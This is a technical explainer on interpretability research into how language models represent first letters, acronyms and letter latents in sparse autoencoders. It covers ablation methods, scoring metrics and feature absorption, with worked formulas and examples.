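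This calculation uses the original embeddings, but attention heads in layers 8 to 11 receive vectors that earlier layers have changed. There is also evidence from the prompts, where the more head 8.11 attended to the right capital, the more its output raised the logit for the matching letter.

The letters already written help the heads find the second and third words, but finding the first word requires another cue. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the vectors that encode the positions of the first and third capitals, but this barely changed head 8.11's attention. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the share of its attention that goes to the start of the text generally falls with distance from the start. When they swapped these shares between the two capitals along with the position vectors, head 8.11's attention shifted from the first word to the third.

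The full circuit adds four heads that pass information about earlier words along the prompt, for a total of eight. To test whether these eight are enough, García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the output of every head in the model with its average over the dataset, then restored the circuit's heads one by one. With no heads restored, the model failed at the task. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the score for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. With all eight restored, the model did slightly better than the original.

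However, all 800 prompts share a template, so the averages still contain whatever the prompts have in common, including the information that an acronym comes next. The test therefore shows that eight heads can supply the specific letters, but not that they can produce acronyms without the rest of the model. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) warn in a later paper, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, that simply deleting everything outside an identified circuit has disastrous results.

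### A later test of the acronym circuit

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) returned to this circuit and five others. They took the eight heads as given and tested the published division into three groups: four letter mover heads, three heads that attend to the previous token, and one head that connects the other two groups. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Haklay and colleagues separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it writes, and used the average change in predictions as the distance between the two heads.

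They then calculated a silhouette score. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is positive when a head is closer to its own group than to any other. The published grouping averaged 0.16, compared with −0.18 for random groupings. Groupings proposed by an AI research agent averaged about zero, although the best one reached 0.30.

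This supports the published grouping only modestly, because there are eight heads, one group contains a single head, and at least one alternative grouping scored higher. The swaps also don't test whether the letter mover heads copy letters.

A more important limit comes from the dataset. García-Carrasco and colleagues excluded ordinary capitalised words such as "_Name" because GPT-2 stores them as single tokens. In their prompts, the first letter is already a separate token, so the heads only have to turn "_C" into "C". This doesn't require information about how a longer token is spelled.

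### Acronyms made from whole words

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a case that does require this knowledge. They gave an 18-layer Anthropic model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it answered "DAG". Its tokeniser marks capitals with a special token that works like a Caps Lock key, so the answer is the single token "dag". The model therefore has to extract three letters from three words and combine them before it writes anything.

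To follow the steps, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the model's neurons in that layer and later ones. They then calculated how much each active latent directly contributed to later latents and to the model's output, and drew the strongest connections as an attribution graph.

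The graph starts with latents for whole words. Three latents are active on "Digital", each responding to the word "digital" in different cases or contexts. They feed latents that promote acronyms that start with D. The latents for "Analytics" feed a group labelled "say _A", which promotes tokens whose second letter is A. Further groups, "say DA_" and "say DAG", combine the letters. These output groups are in layer 13 and later.

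A search for a D unit on the word "Digital" could easily miss this path, because the latents there look like word latents and the letter becomes visible only where the model prepares its answer. The model may still have a latent for "this token starts with D", since the simplified graph leaves out many weaker connections. But the graph does show that a letter can affect the output without such a latent being prominent. The search for alphabet latents would also miss "say _A", which promotes tokens that share their second letter, not their first.

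Ameisen and colleagues checked these connections in the original model by multiplying the activations of one group of latents by −1, which changes each activation twice as much as setting it to zero would. Suppressing the latents for a word weakened the latents for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". These results support the main steps of the graph. The reported effects are probably on the large side, though, because the researchers chose the range of layers that suppressed the answer most for each group.

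They also kept the model's attention fixed at its original values, so the graph shows what information moves between words but not why the model attends to those words. "National" had little direct effect on the answer, and they suggest that it mainly influences attention. The GPT-2 experiments are more informative about attention because they tested how a head finds the right capital letter, but they covered only words whose first letter is a separate token.

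The graph covers one prompt, and other models may handle acronyms differently. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for popular open-weight models. According to the software package's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, users can also set latents to chosen values and see how the output changes. A useful first experiment would be to replace "Digital" with words such as "Dental" and "Global", and check whether the latents labelled as promoting D stay active for "Dental" but not for "Global".

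## Testing whether the model uses the unit

Latent 7657 belongs to a separate autoencoder that researchers trained on the activations of the already trained Gemma 2 2B. It could therefore fire on every capital L-token even if no later layer of the model used the direction it describes. A neuron is part of the model, but its output may also make no difference to the predictions. To test whether the model uses a latent or neuron, a researcher has to change it and see whether the model's answers change.

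*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most latents had no effect on the computation of models trained on formal languages, which follow exact artificial grammars. The researchers expect the same in natural language, but the support they cite is a similar result in a restricted setting.

A latent's effect can also differ from what its firing suggests. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most. They checked whether the latent fired on those tokens, and whether boosting it after the neutral prompt "In my experience," made the model more likely to write one of them. Latents in the first half of the network tended to fire on their tokens without promoting them, while those in the last third tended to do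 the reverse.

A latent can affect the output even if it doesn't promote the tokens it fires on. One latent in layer 8 fires on "_primary" and barely raises the probability of that word. But when Arad and colleagues boosted it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent supplied information about the word just read. A letter latent in an early layer could work the same way, so the test needs a prompt in which the model has to use the letter.

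### Removing one latent from a spelling prompt

Chanin and colleagues built such a test for Gemma 2 2B from their first-letter prompts. For the word "dog", it works as follows:

1. Write a prompt with a few solved examples, ending in "dog has the first letter:".
2. Check that the model answers "_D".
3. Insert the autoencoder at one layer, at the token "_dog", and add its reconstruction error back.
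4. Compute a score for how strongly the model favours D over the other letters.
5. Set one latent to zero at "_dog", run the remaining layers and compute the score again.
6. Restore the latent and repeat with the next one.

For the check in step 2, each prompt had ten randomly chosen examples before the test word. The model identified first letters accurately for tokens of every length, but it spelled whole tokens less accurately as they got longer. A test based on full spellings would therefore often measure how removing a latent changes an answer that was already wrong.

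The error term in step 3 comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025). When they removed the error terms of residual-stream autoencoders in a test of subject-verb agreement, the model's performance fell sharply.

The error may contain some of the letter information that the autoencoder failed to capture. Keeping the error leaves that information in the model's vector even when the latent is set to zero. A researcher can check for it by projecting the error onto the letter probe's direction.

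Step 5 tests only words on which the latent fires. If its activation on "_dog" is already zero, setting it to zero has no effect, even if the model uses the latent on other words. Including such words in the average makes a latent with poor recall look less important than it is on the words where it fires. It is better to report the average effect on the words where it fires, along with the share of words they make up.

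### Scoring the answer

The score compares the right letter with the average wrong one. If $g[l]$ is the logit for the capital letter $l$ at the end of the prompt and $y$ is the right letter, it is

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

An alternative subtracts only the highest wrong logit:

$$m_{max} = g[y] - \max_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

The acronym experiments on GPT-2 used this second kind of score. The invented logits below show how the two scores can differ for "dog" after three ablations.

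| | D | B | Each of the other 24 letters | $m$ | $m_{max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 18 | 12 | 10 | 7.92 | 6 |
| The logit for D falls | 14 | 12 | 10 | 3.92 | 2 |
| The logit for B rises | 18 | 19 | 10 | 7.64 | −1 |
| The other 24 logits rise | 18 | 12 | 12 | 6.00 | 6 |

Before ablation, the wrong logits average $(12 + 24 \times 10)/25 = 10.08$, which gives $m = 7.92$. When the logit for D falls by 4, both scores fall by 4. When the logit for B rises by 7, the model's answer changes from D to B, but $m$ falls by only 7/25, or 0.28. The last row shows the opposite problem, since $m$ falls by 1.92 although D's lead over its closest rival is unchanged.

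Chanin and colleagues expected the two scores to agree in practice, because removing a latent that carries the right letter should mostly lower that letter's logit. They tried both scores in layers 0 to 3 when measuring feature absorption and got curves of nearly the same shape. Computing both for a new unit takes almost no extra work.

Neither score detects a general shift away from letters. If an ablation lowered all 26 logits by 5, both scores would stay the same, even though the model might now answer with an ordinary word. Measuring how often the model still writes the right letter would reveal this.

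The sign of the effect depends on the order of subtraction. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives −4 for the second row of the table, but the pseudocode in Chanin and colleagues' appendix subtracts the new score from the old one, which would give +4.

### Estimating many ablations at once

Testing one candidate by exact ablation takes one extra run of the model per word. Comparing it with every other active latent would take about 273,000 runs for a single autoencoder, because there are 2,600 words with about 105 active latents on each.

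A gradient gives a cheaper estimate. It measures how fast the score changes as a latent's activation changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every latent in the layer. Multiplying the gradient by the full change, from $f_i$ down to zero, gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

This method, called attribution patching, assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as the activation falls to zero. Suppose a latent's activation is 10 and the score is 8. The score stays at 8 as the activation falls from 10 to 5, then drops steadily to 4 as the activation falls to 0. The true ablation effect is −4, but the gradient at 10 is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

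Integrated gradients fixes much of this by averaging the gradient over several points between zero and the original activation. Marks and colleagues used ten points. In the example, these are the activations 0 through 9. The gradient is 0.8 at the five points below 5 and zero at the other five, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −10 × 0.4 = −4, which matches the true effect.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 grammar prompts. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the residual stream of early layers, where integrated gradients did much better. This matters for spelling because much of the research on letter latents is in early layers. Chanin and colleagues also used integrated gradients when they had to compare many latents.

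Integrated gradients can still misestimate the effect of a single latent. If the researcher scales all the layer's latents down together to save time, each latent's gradient is measured while the others are also weaker than normal. When two latents can each supply the same letter, the method may assign an effect to both, although removing either one alone would change nothing. A sensible compromise is to rank all latents with integrated gradients and then measure the exact effect of ablating each of the top few.

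### Replacing one letter with another

As with the edits to GPT-J's embeddings, making the model give a particular wrong letter is stronger evidence that it uses the unit than lowering its score for the right letter.

Chanin and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 2B's latents. They picked a random new letter for each word and found the latents that best matched the probes for the original letter and the new one. They set the original letter's latent to zero, then set the new letter's latent to its average activation on words that start with that letter. If $i$ is the original latent, $j$ the new one and $c_j$ that average activation, the model's vector at the word becomes

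$$a' = a - f_i d_i + (c_j - f_j)\,d_j$$

With the latents for D and T, a complete success would make the model answer "_T" for "dog". Using the average activation keeps the size of the added vector within the model's normal range. Much larger values can cause repetition like that Arad and colleagues saw with "school".

They ran the test on all the Gemma Scope residual-stream autoencoders in layers 0 to 9 with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The best autoencoders in layers 7 to 9 achieved what they call a substantial replacement. Since they didn't try layers 10 to 17, the best layer for editing could be later. The smaller autoencoders worked better than the larger ones.

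The edit's effect varied widely around the averages, from changing the answer completely for some words to having no effect on others. Its success also depended on both the original letter and the new one. Chanin and colleagues examined this dependence in two layer 7 autoencoders, using 100 words for each original letter. They measured the fall in the probability of the correct letter separately from the rise in the probability of the new one.

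Editing worked best at an L0 of about 75 to 150. Recall may explain this better than F1 does. Every word in the test starts with the original letter, so when a latent fails to fire, the edit has nothing to remove, while its false firings on other words don't matter. Recall rises with L0, which would favour less sparse autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues connect the result with the latents' higher F1 scores in the 75 to 150 range, but average F1 in layers 0 to 12 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50.

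The edit combines a removal and an addition, which test different things. If adding the T latent alone makes the model answer T, its decoder direction can change the answer, but the model may still rely on something else when it reads a real T-word. Removing the T latent on real T-words tests whether the model relies on that latent. A report should therefore give results for the removal alone, the addition alone and both together.

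### When the letter has left the word

All these tests change the vector at the word. That change can't affect the model's answer once attention heads have copied the letter to the colon, where the model writes the answer.

Chanin and colleagues located this point in Gemma 2 2B by activation patching, the method used to find the acronym circuit in GPT-2. In their sample prompt, the first-letter information moved from the word to the answer position at around layer 18 of the model's 26 layers, so they limited their ablation-based measurements to layers 0 to 17. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for autoencoders, avoids this limit by measuring how much each latent contributes to the probe direction instead of using ablation. This works in every layer, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the contribution.

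The layer 18 result comes from one prompt in one model, and the layer could be earlier or later with a longer prompt or another task. To check whether a layer is worth testing, the same kind of patching can replace the whole residual vector at "_dog" with the vector at "_cat" from a matching prompt. If the answer changes from D to C, the letter, or the information needed to work it out, is still at the word's position in that layer. If the answer stays D, ablating any single latent there is very unlikely to affect it.

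In later layers, the researcher can ablate latents at the colon instead. This tests units for the letter the model is about to write, such as the alphabet latents in layer 25, so it can't replace the missing test at the word.

### Choosing a baseline for neurons

Zero is a natural baseline for a latent, because a latent is at zero on most tokens. A neuron may never be near zero in ordinary use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure the difference. They take a pair of prompts that differ in one property and compare the unit's activation on the original, $a$, with its activation on the partner, $a'$. If the researcher sets the unit to the value $v$, their formula for the dose comes to

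$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}$$

The dose is 1 if the unit keeps its original value and −1 if it takes the partner's value. Suppose the original word is "dog" and the partner is "cat". If a D latent activates at 8 on "dog" and 0 on "cat", setting it to zero gives a dose of −1, the same dose that a word with another initial would produce. If a neuron activates at 8 on "dog" and 6 on "cat", setting it to zero gives a dose of −7. Setting the neuron to zero removes the difference between the two words and then pushes the model much further in the same direction.

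Ahmad and colleagues tested neurons and other components in four models that judged whether statements were true. The effects changed roughly linearly with the dose between 1 and −1, but levelled off beyond −1. A large effect from zeroing an alphabet neuron could therefore come partly from an activation that the model never normally has. Replacing the activation with the neuron's value on a word that starts with a different letter avoids this.

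### Controls for a positive result

A fall in the score after removing a D latent has several possible explanations, and each needs its own comparison.

Removing any large vector might disturb the answer, so the test needs a comparison with random latents that are active on the same word and have a similar size (activation times the length of the decoder direction). A latent picked at random from all 16,000 would usually be inactive on "_dog", so removing it would do nothing, and any effect of the tested latent would look large by comparison. Several random draws are better than one. Arad and colleagues used ten for each set size when they checked that their method of selecting latents did better than chance.

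**Other letters.** Most D latents sometimes fire on words that start with another letter. If the latent represents D, removing it from such a word should lower the logit for D and leave the correct letter's logit roughly unchanged. If the correct letter's logit falls instead, the latent is probably supporting the word in some other way. The edit test allows a similar check, since a T latent should raise the logit for T more than the logit for any other letter.

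The same latent can be removed from "dog" in a prompt for an unrelated task, such as giving the word's plural or its French translation. If the model does equally badly on that task, the latent carries information about the whole word. For GPT-J, the equivalent check was to ask the model to define words whose embeddings had been edited.

Removing the letter probe's direction from a word latent before ablating the latent shows whether that direction or the rest of the latent affects the answer. Chanin and colleagues ran this test on the latent for "short".

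The spread of effects matters as well as the average. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which steering a model along a fixed direction affected different inputs differently, sometimes in the opposite way to what was intended. An average effect of −2 could come from −2 on every word, or from −10 on a fifth of the words and nothing on the rest. Only an effect on every word would support a general claim about words that start with D.

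### Backup and null results

An ablation can also underestimate a unit's contribution, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. In the simplest case, a second latent carries the same information. If two active latents each supply enough of the D direction for the right answer, removing only one may change little, even though removing both makes the model fail. Removing them together avoids this problem. Marks and colleagues eliminated their models' ability to make verbs agree with subjects by removing only a few of the latents they had identified.

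Later components can also respond to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers removed one attention layer from a model recalling facts, another attention layer had a larger effect on the answer than before. The paper doesn't establish whether the same happens with features.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right next token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair for many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better after the ablation. They traced perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual vector, and dividing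 by the smaller size makes the remaining contributions larger.

Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the removed signal in the intact model, and that they counteract it less when it shrinks. Of the 81 directions they tested downstream of the main neurons, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, but the two teams studied different tasks and components. Either way, an ablation measures the net change after the rest of the model has responded, which may be much smaller than the unit's contribution.

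For a letter latent, then, an effect near zero has several possible causes:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The latent was inactive on the word | Record its activation before ablation |
| The letter had already moved to the answer position | Replace the word's whole vector with another word's |
| Another latent supplies the same letter | Ablate all the active latents that align with the probe |
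| The reconstruction error contains the letter | Project the error onto the probe direction |
| Later layers recover the letter from the rest of the word | Run a letter probe on later layers after the ablation |

If none of these explains the null result, the result is good evidence that the answer on this prompt doesn't depend on the latent at that layer. The model could still use the latent on other prompts, and the latent's label could still be correct.

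### From spelling prompts to ordinary text

Chanin and colleagues' interventions all use prompts where the task is to give a first letter. A positive result shows that the model can use the latent in spelling tasks. Most text involves no such task, so the latent might have little effect there, or a quite different one.

Some causal evidence about letters comes from ordinary text. Marks and colleagues grouped passages from The Pile, a large collection of text, by how Pythia-70M processed them, then looked for the latents that most affected its predictions in each group. One group involved continuing numbered sequences, such as "Chapter 1" and "Chapter 2". The latents that mattered most there included some in layer 3 that seem to advance many different numbers and letters to the next in order. These latents involve a letter's place in a sequence, so the result doesn't establish that the model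 uses "starts with L" when it reads a word like "lamp".

The acronym "DAG" is more relevant to that question because the model had to take first letters from whole words. But the strongest path in that example didn't include a separate latent for a word's first letter.

A researcher could test a letter latent on ordinary text by removing it wherever it fires in a large sample and measuring how the model's predictions change, both for the next token and for later ones. This test also needs the matched random latents as a comparison. Effects are most likely in passages with acronyms, alphabetical lists or alliteration, so the researcher should report those passages separately.

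An average over all the text could easily miss the latent's effect. If removing the latent lowers the correct token's logit by 2 in one firing out of 500 and does nothing otherwise, the average effect is only −0.004. Rushing and Nanda faced a similar problem with attention heads, most of which matter on only a small share of tokens. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. An early letter latent acts through later layers, so we would have to select tokens by an estimate of its total effect, using a method such as integrated gradients, and then run exact ablation on those tokens.

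## Why a letter latent fails to fire on some words

A letter latent can score well and still miss common words. Latent 6510, the S latent in a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000 latents, L0 of 59), has an F1 of 0.81. On a sample prompt with several S-words, it fired on every one except "_short". The letter probe classifies "_short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is available at that token. Latent 1085, the latent for variants of the word "short", fires there instead. Chanin and colleagues traced this failure to feature absorption.

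### How the latent for "short" supplies the S

A latent's contribution to the S direction is its activation times the part of its decoder direction that lies along the probe:

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat{p})$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. If the decoder directions also have length 1, then $d_i \cdot \hat{p}$ is simply the cosine similarity between the two. For latent 1085 it is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for 6510, which must therefore be about 0.6. But 1085 activates about five times as strongly as 6510. Since 6510 is silent on "_short", this comparison only makes sense with its activation on other S-words. If 6510 normally activates at 10 (an invented figure), the contributions are:

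- latent 6510 on a typical S-word: 10 × 0.6 = 6
- latent 1085 on "_short": 50 × 0.12 = 6

So the reconstruction of "_short" contains about as much of the S direction as the reconstruction of any other S-word.

To check whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues then ran the ablation procedure from the previous section on each latent active at "_short". Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while zeroing any of the others had an effect well below 0.5. If the reconstruction error or the other latents had carried enough information about the letter by themselves, the score would have stayed about the same without 1085.

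However, zeroing 1085 also removes everything else it represents about "short", and a model that has lost the word might be unable to name its first letter. To separate the two, they took the S component out of the decoder direction before the ablation, leaving

$$d' = d - (d \cdot \hat{p})\,\hat{p}$$

Zeroing the latent now subtracts only the part about the word and leaves the S component in place. The score no longer dropped, so losing the rest of the word latent wasn't what had lowered it. The answer depended on the S component, even though that component accounts for only about 1.4% of the direction's squared length (0.12²). This conclusion is reached by elimination, and subtracting the S component alone would test it more directly.

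### Why absorption lowers the training loss

"Short" is one of many words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues call this a hierarchy, with "starts with S" as the parent feature and "short" as the child. An autoencoder that represents them separately needs two active latents for "_short", and the sparsity penalty applies to both.

Their proof uses two perpendicular directions of length 1, $s$ for the letter and $w$ for the word. The vector at "_short" is $s + w$, and the vector at any other S-word is $s$. They consider a family of autoencoders that differ in one number, $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

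| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $s - \delta w$ | $s$ |
| Child latent | $w$ | $w + \delta s$ |

On "_short", the parent latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the child's is 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (w + \delta s) = s + w$$

which is exact for any $\delta$. Other S-words activate only the parent latent, at 1, and their reconstruction is exact too. The only part of the loss that changes is the penalty. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is, the average sum of activations is

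$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, this falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

One might suspect a trick here, because the child's decoder direction gets longer as $\delta$ rises. A longer direction lets a latent contribute the same amount with a smaller activation, which lowers this kind of penalty for free. Many autoencoders prevent it by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The child's activation then has to be $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the cost becomes

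$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

At $\delta = 1$ this is 0.05 × 1.414 + 0.20, or about 0.27. The reduction shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.03, but the total still keeps falling from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$.

Gemma Scope's penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their activations. In this example, "_short" has two active latents at any $\delta$ below 1 and one at $\delta = 1$. The penalty therefore stays at 0.30 until the parent latent is completely off, then drops to 0.25.

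### Toy autoencoders with known features

The proof shows that absorption gives a lower loss within one family of weights, but training might never reach those weights. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does, using artificial data with known features. They represented four features as perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each, always with a strength of 1. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on 100 million of these inputs.

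When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature occur only when the first was present, while keeping it in 5% of inputs. The latent for the first feature now fired only when the second was absent, and the latent for the second had a decoder direction that combined the two. The other two latents were unaffected.

A shortage of latents can't be why the parent latent failed to fire, because there was one latent for each feature. The parent latent never fired without its feature, so its precision was 1 and its top examples would all have been correct. But it missed the fifth of its feature's occurrences in which the child feature was also present, so its recall was 0.8.

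Real features vary in strength, so the researchers next let the parent's strength vary, and the parent latent no longer switched off cleanly:

| Strength of parent feature | Strength of child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values fit the formula for decoder directions of length 1. With $\delta = 0.78$, the child's activation should be $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2}$, or 1.27, and the parent's should be 1 − 0.78, or 0.22. The child latent always adds the two directions in the same proportion, so when the parent feature is strong, the parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference. At a strength of 0.75, the child latent already adds enough of the parent direction, so the parent latent doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues call the weak firing partial absorption.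 An unusually weak activation of a letter latent on a common word can therefore have the same cause as a miss.

The parent latent can fire more weakly even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When 5% of the child feature's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent's activation was 0.67 on inputs with both features and 1.00 on inputs with the parent feature alone.

All of these autoencoders had a penalty on the sum of activations. Batch top-k autoencoders have no such penalty and instead keep only the largest activations in each batch, an average of $k$ per input, and set the rest to zero. Chanin and colleagues trained one with $k = 2$ on twelve features. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of inputs. Absorption appeared just as clearly. Inputs contained an average of 2.14 features, slightly more than the autoencoder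 could represent separately. Merging the parent into the child lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.9, which is within the limit. The result shows that a tight limit is enough to cause absorption, but not that a looser one would.

### What keeps the S latent silent

If the vector at "_short" contains the S direction, the encoder row of the S latent should detect it, yet the latent doesn't fire. The toy autoencoders suggest that this can happen because the encoder row subtracts the child's direction, as in $s - \delta w$, while the decoder direction remains $s$.

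Zhang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in 36 public autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, examining tokens on which a narrower latent fired and the letter latent didn't. Half were ReLU autoencoders, in which a latent fires whenever its input is positive. The other half were top-k autoencoders, which keep the $K$ largest activations on each token.

In the top-k autoencoders with $K = 20$, the letter latent's value before the top-k cut was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. So the letter latent usually did detect the letter, but at least $K$ other latents had higher values. In the less sparse autoencoders, with $K$ at 80 or more, the letter latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, well outside the top $K$.

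In a ReLU autoencoder, a latent is silent when its value before the ReLU is zero or below. Even when the letter latent was silent, that value ranked in the top 0.3% to 3% of all latents. A high rank before the threshold or cut therefore suggests that the encoder still responds to the letter.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the encoder rows of letter latents were nearly perpendicular to those of narrower latents. This may still be compatible with the subtraction in the toy model, because a row that subtracted 79 word directions equally would have a cosine similarity of only about −0.11 with each.

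### Measuring the absorption rate

To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues defined a rate for each letter. They first choose the letter's main latents with their test for feature splitting, so that a letter split by case doesn't count as absorbed. They then collect the tokens that the letter probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. For each of these tokens, they estimate the ablation effect of every active latent with integrated gradients. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the strongest effect passes two tests:

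- its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. If a letter has more than 200 misses, the number absorbed is estimated from a random sample of 200.

The cosine threshold is a weak filter. Gemma 2 2B's residual vectors have 2,304 entries, and in a space that large about one random direction in nine would pass it. Chanin and colleagues use it mainly to avoid running ablations on latents obviously unrelated to the letter. Most of the absorbing latents they found had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. The ablation threshold is stricter, and they report that values from 0.5 to 3.0 all work about equally well.

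*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones. In Gemma Scope, wider and sparser autoencoders had higher absorption rates, and the rates showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17. Rates varied widely by letter, and different autoencoders absorbed different letters, so an average over the alphabet is a poor guide to the rate for any one letter.

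Absorption also occurred in two other models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It appeared in autoencoders trained on the first eight layers of each model with a penalty on the sum of activations, and in top-k autoencoders trained on Llama, although the sample was small.

Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in their 36 autoencoders with a criterion that takes less compute than ablation. They count a token as absorbed if another latent supplies at least 40% of the vector's component along the probe while the main latents do not fire. Top-k autoencoders with about 65,000 latents had average absorption rates of 22% to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. Rates were at most 2.4% for top-k autoencoders with an L0 of 160 or more and at most 7.8% for ReLU autoencoders.

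These figures give each letter equal weight. When Zhang and colleagues pooled all tokens for the 65,000-latent top-k autoencoder at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 41%, which suggests that absorption is more common for letters with many tokens than for those with few.

### Why the original rate is probably too low

Chanin and colleagues consider their absorption rate an underestimate. Their metric misses cases in which two latents each supply half of the letter information, because neither has a dominant effect. It also misses partial absorption, because it doesn't count a token if the main latent fires even faintly. The metric relies on ablation, so it doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B.

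Chanin and colleagues describe a version without ablation that would fix all three. For each latent $i$ active on the token, it calculates the share of the probe component that the latent supplies:

$$\frac{f_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat{p})}{a \cdot \hat{p}}$$

A researcher can add up these shares over several latents and allow the main latents a small share. *SAEBench* does this and counts cases in which the main latents only partly capture the letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-2 autoencoders, one for full absorption and one for the average fraction that other latents contribute.

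The share can exceed 1, so it needs careful interpretation. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a single latent supplied 2.05 times the S component of the vector for "stal", so the rest of the reconstruction must have contributed in the opposite direction. The original rate is safer evidence that absorption affects the model's answers, but the share gives a better estimate of how much absorption there is.

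### Misses with other causes

A letter latent can also fail to fire when no other latent has absorbed its role. Zhang and colleagues found that letter latents often missed Indonesian verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-". Of the missed verbs that the probe classified correctly, only 1 of 84 with "ber-" and 6 of 243 with "meN-" met the criterion for absorption. They attribute these misses to the model, which seems to encode the first letter of such words only weakly.

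Very sparse ReLU autoencoders, with an L0 below about 50, had a different problem. They had no real letter latent, and their main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens. Other latents didn't absorb the missed tokens, so absorption rates were low. These autoencoders would look good on absorption rate alone, so the rate needs to be read alongside recall.

Across whole autoencoders, the share of tokens missed had almost no correlation with the absorption rate (0.15). Zhang and colleagues then counted only misses on which another latent fired that was at least five times as likely to fire on the letter's tokens as chance would predict, and that wasn't simply a subset of the main latent. This count correlated with the absorption rate at 0.95. It needs labels and activations but no ablations, so it is a convenient first check on a list of missed words.

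### Whether "starts with S" is the model's own feature

Calling it a failure when latent 6510 doesn't fire on "_short" assumes that the latent should represent "starts with S". People chose that label, and they also chose the labels used to train the probe. If the model has no feature that covers exactly the words starting with S, the latent may be correctly representing something else.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, accepts that human concepts don't always match single features. For example, "is letter L" might really be "is capital L or lowercase L" in the model. The ablation on "_short" partly addresses this objection, because it showed that Gemma 2 2B's answer depended on the component along the probe. The probe direction therefore matters when the model names a first letter, but it could still be a mixture of several features that the model represents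 separately.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for such a mismatch. For each letter in each autoencoder, they found the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. That latent was a reasonable match for the letter in only 5% of the 936 cases, where a reasonable match means that at least 70% of the tokens it fired on started with the letter. In the most common case, the latent fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but its total number of tokens was 2.7 times the letter's. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", where the B starts the second word. They describe the typical latent as tracking "the letter near the start". Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead didn't raise the share of reasonable matches above 5%.

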